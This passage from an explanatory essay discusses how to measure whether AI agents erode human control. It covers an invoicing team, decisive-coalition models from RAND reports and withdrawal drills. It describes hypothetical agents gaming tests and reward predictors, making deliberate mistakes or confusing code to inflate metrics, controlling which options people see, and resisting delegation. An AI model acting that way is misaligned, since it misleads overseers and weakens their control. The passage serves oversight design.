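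About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of all use. But the low figure for software is little evidence that engineers can still take over. The rating scheme treats help with technical tasks as harmless, and the researchers don't count a lost skill as disempowering unless people need it to see the world accurately, judge it or act on their values. They give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. By that definition, engineers who forget how to restart an invoicing system may have lost nothing important as long as the agent is available. The researchers also assessed each conversation separately, so they couldn't track skills lost gradually over many conversations.

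The users' ratings are more relevant to engineers. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were below average when users showed signs, often including regret, of having acted against their values, but above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Engineers who don't realize they no longer understand a program may likewise rate the agent highly.

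### Counting who decides

None of these measures shows whether an institution still needs people's agreement. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organization RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose measuring this with social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A decisive coalition is a group that can settle a decision if its members agree. It is minimal if losing any one member would end that power. They would track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human.

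Suppose any two of the three invoicing engineers can approve a change. The three possible pairs are the minimal coalitions, and all are human. If the company gives two AI reviewers the same vote and still requires two approvals, there are ten minimal coalitions. Three have two engineers, six have an engineer and an AI, and one has two AIs. People hold 12 of the 20 places in these coalitions, or 60%, but the two AIs can approve a change without an engineer. Requiring at least one engineer's approval would remove the all-AI coalition. Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum requirements of this kind for high-stakes areas such as infrastructure and the military.

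People can also lose influence without losing any votes. If an agent chooses which designs engineers see, the engineers may approve every change and never learn about the design they would have preferred. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this agenda control and considers it the most subtle of three ways AI can erode people's power, along with removing people from decisions and giving AIs a vote. Boudreaux suggests also tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. RAND is developing "agency audits" that would assess these effects when a new model comes out.

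In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. The model allows that coalition to be a few executives or a group of AIs, so an institution has to track both the coalition's size and the share of its members who are human. Neither number measures competence, since an engineer who approves everything counts the same as one who reads the code. Moon and Boudreaux therefore also recommend testing whether an organization could restore human decision-making if it had to. A tax office, for example, could run a withdrawal test on the whole institution by deciding a week's cases without AI.

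### When people know about the test

Engineers who know a drill is coming will study the night before, so the results show what they can do with preparation they wouldn't have in a real outage. Unannounced drills are more realistic, but they interrupt other work and can feel like a trap.

People can improve the more easily collected measures without learning anything. A reviewer can leave a window open to lengthen the recorded review time, or reject a few harmless changes to look alert. Colleagues can warn one another about planted errors. People have more reason to do these things if their pay depends on the results. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. A company could report results only for whole teams, but this wouldn't hide individual results in a team of three, where everyone knows who was on call. It would probably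 do better to let the engineers run the drills themselves and promise to keep individual results out of performance reviews, though this works only if the engineers believe the promise.

An agent that knows which faults the test might use could write excellent instructions for those faults and no others. The company should therefore keep the list of faults where agents can't read it and replace each fault after using it.

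### Training signals and audits

The withdrawal test would be the best training signal, because it measures the result a developer wants, but it is far too slow. Training on 100,000 rewrites, with eight 90-minute drills for each, would take 1.2 million hours of engineers' time. A developer could instead run drills on a few hundred rewrites, train a model to predict the results from the code and documentation, and use its predictions as part of the reward. The agent would probably learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes, for instance by writing longer documentation if the predictor overrated length. So the developer would also need drills that were never used in training, to check whether engineers were really doing better.

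Developers can use planted errors to help choose which approvals to train on. Benchmarks like HumanAgencyBench could easily supply a training reward, since a model does the grading, but an agent could satisfy the rubric without helping anyone learn. For now, these benchmarks are more useful for spotting changes between versions of a model.

Review time and override rates should be used only for audits. An agent rewarded for longer reviews could write confusing code, and one rewarded for overrides could make deliberate mistakes. Users' ratings are also a poor signal, because people can give high ratings without noticing that they've lost understanding or control. Training a model to predict people's preferences doesn't clearly solve this. *Who's in Charge?* tested such a model on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the replies that the model scored highest didn't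 much change how often replies were disempowering.

The human share of decisive coalitions is also unsuitable as a reward, because it would give the agent a reason to resist when people wanted to delegate. The company should set a minimum share itself and audit whether it is met. Engineers' recorded explanations also belong in audits, because an agent rewarded for good explanations could write scripts for the engineers to read.
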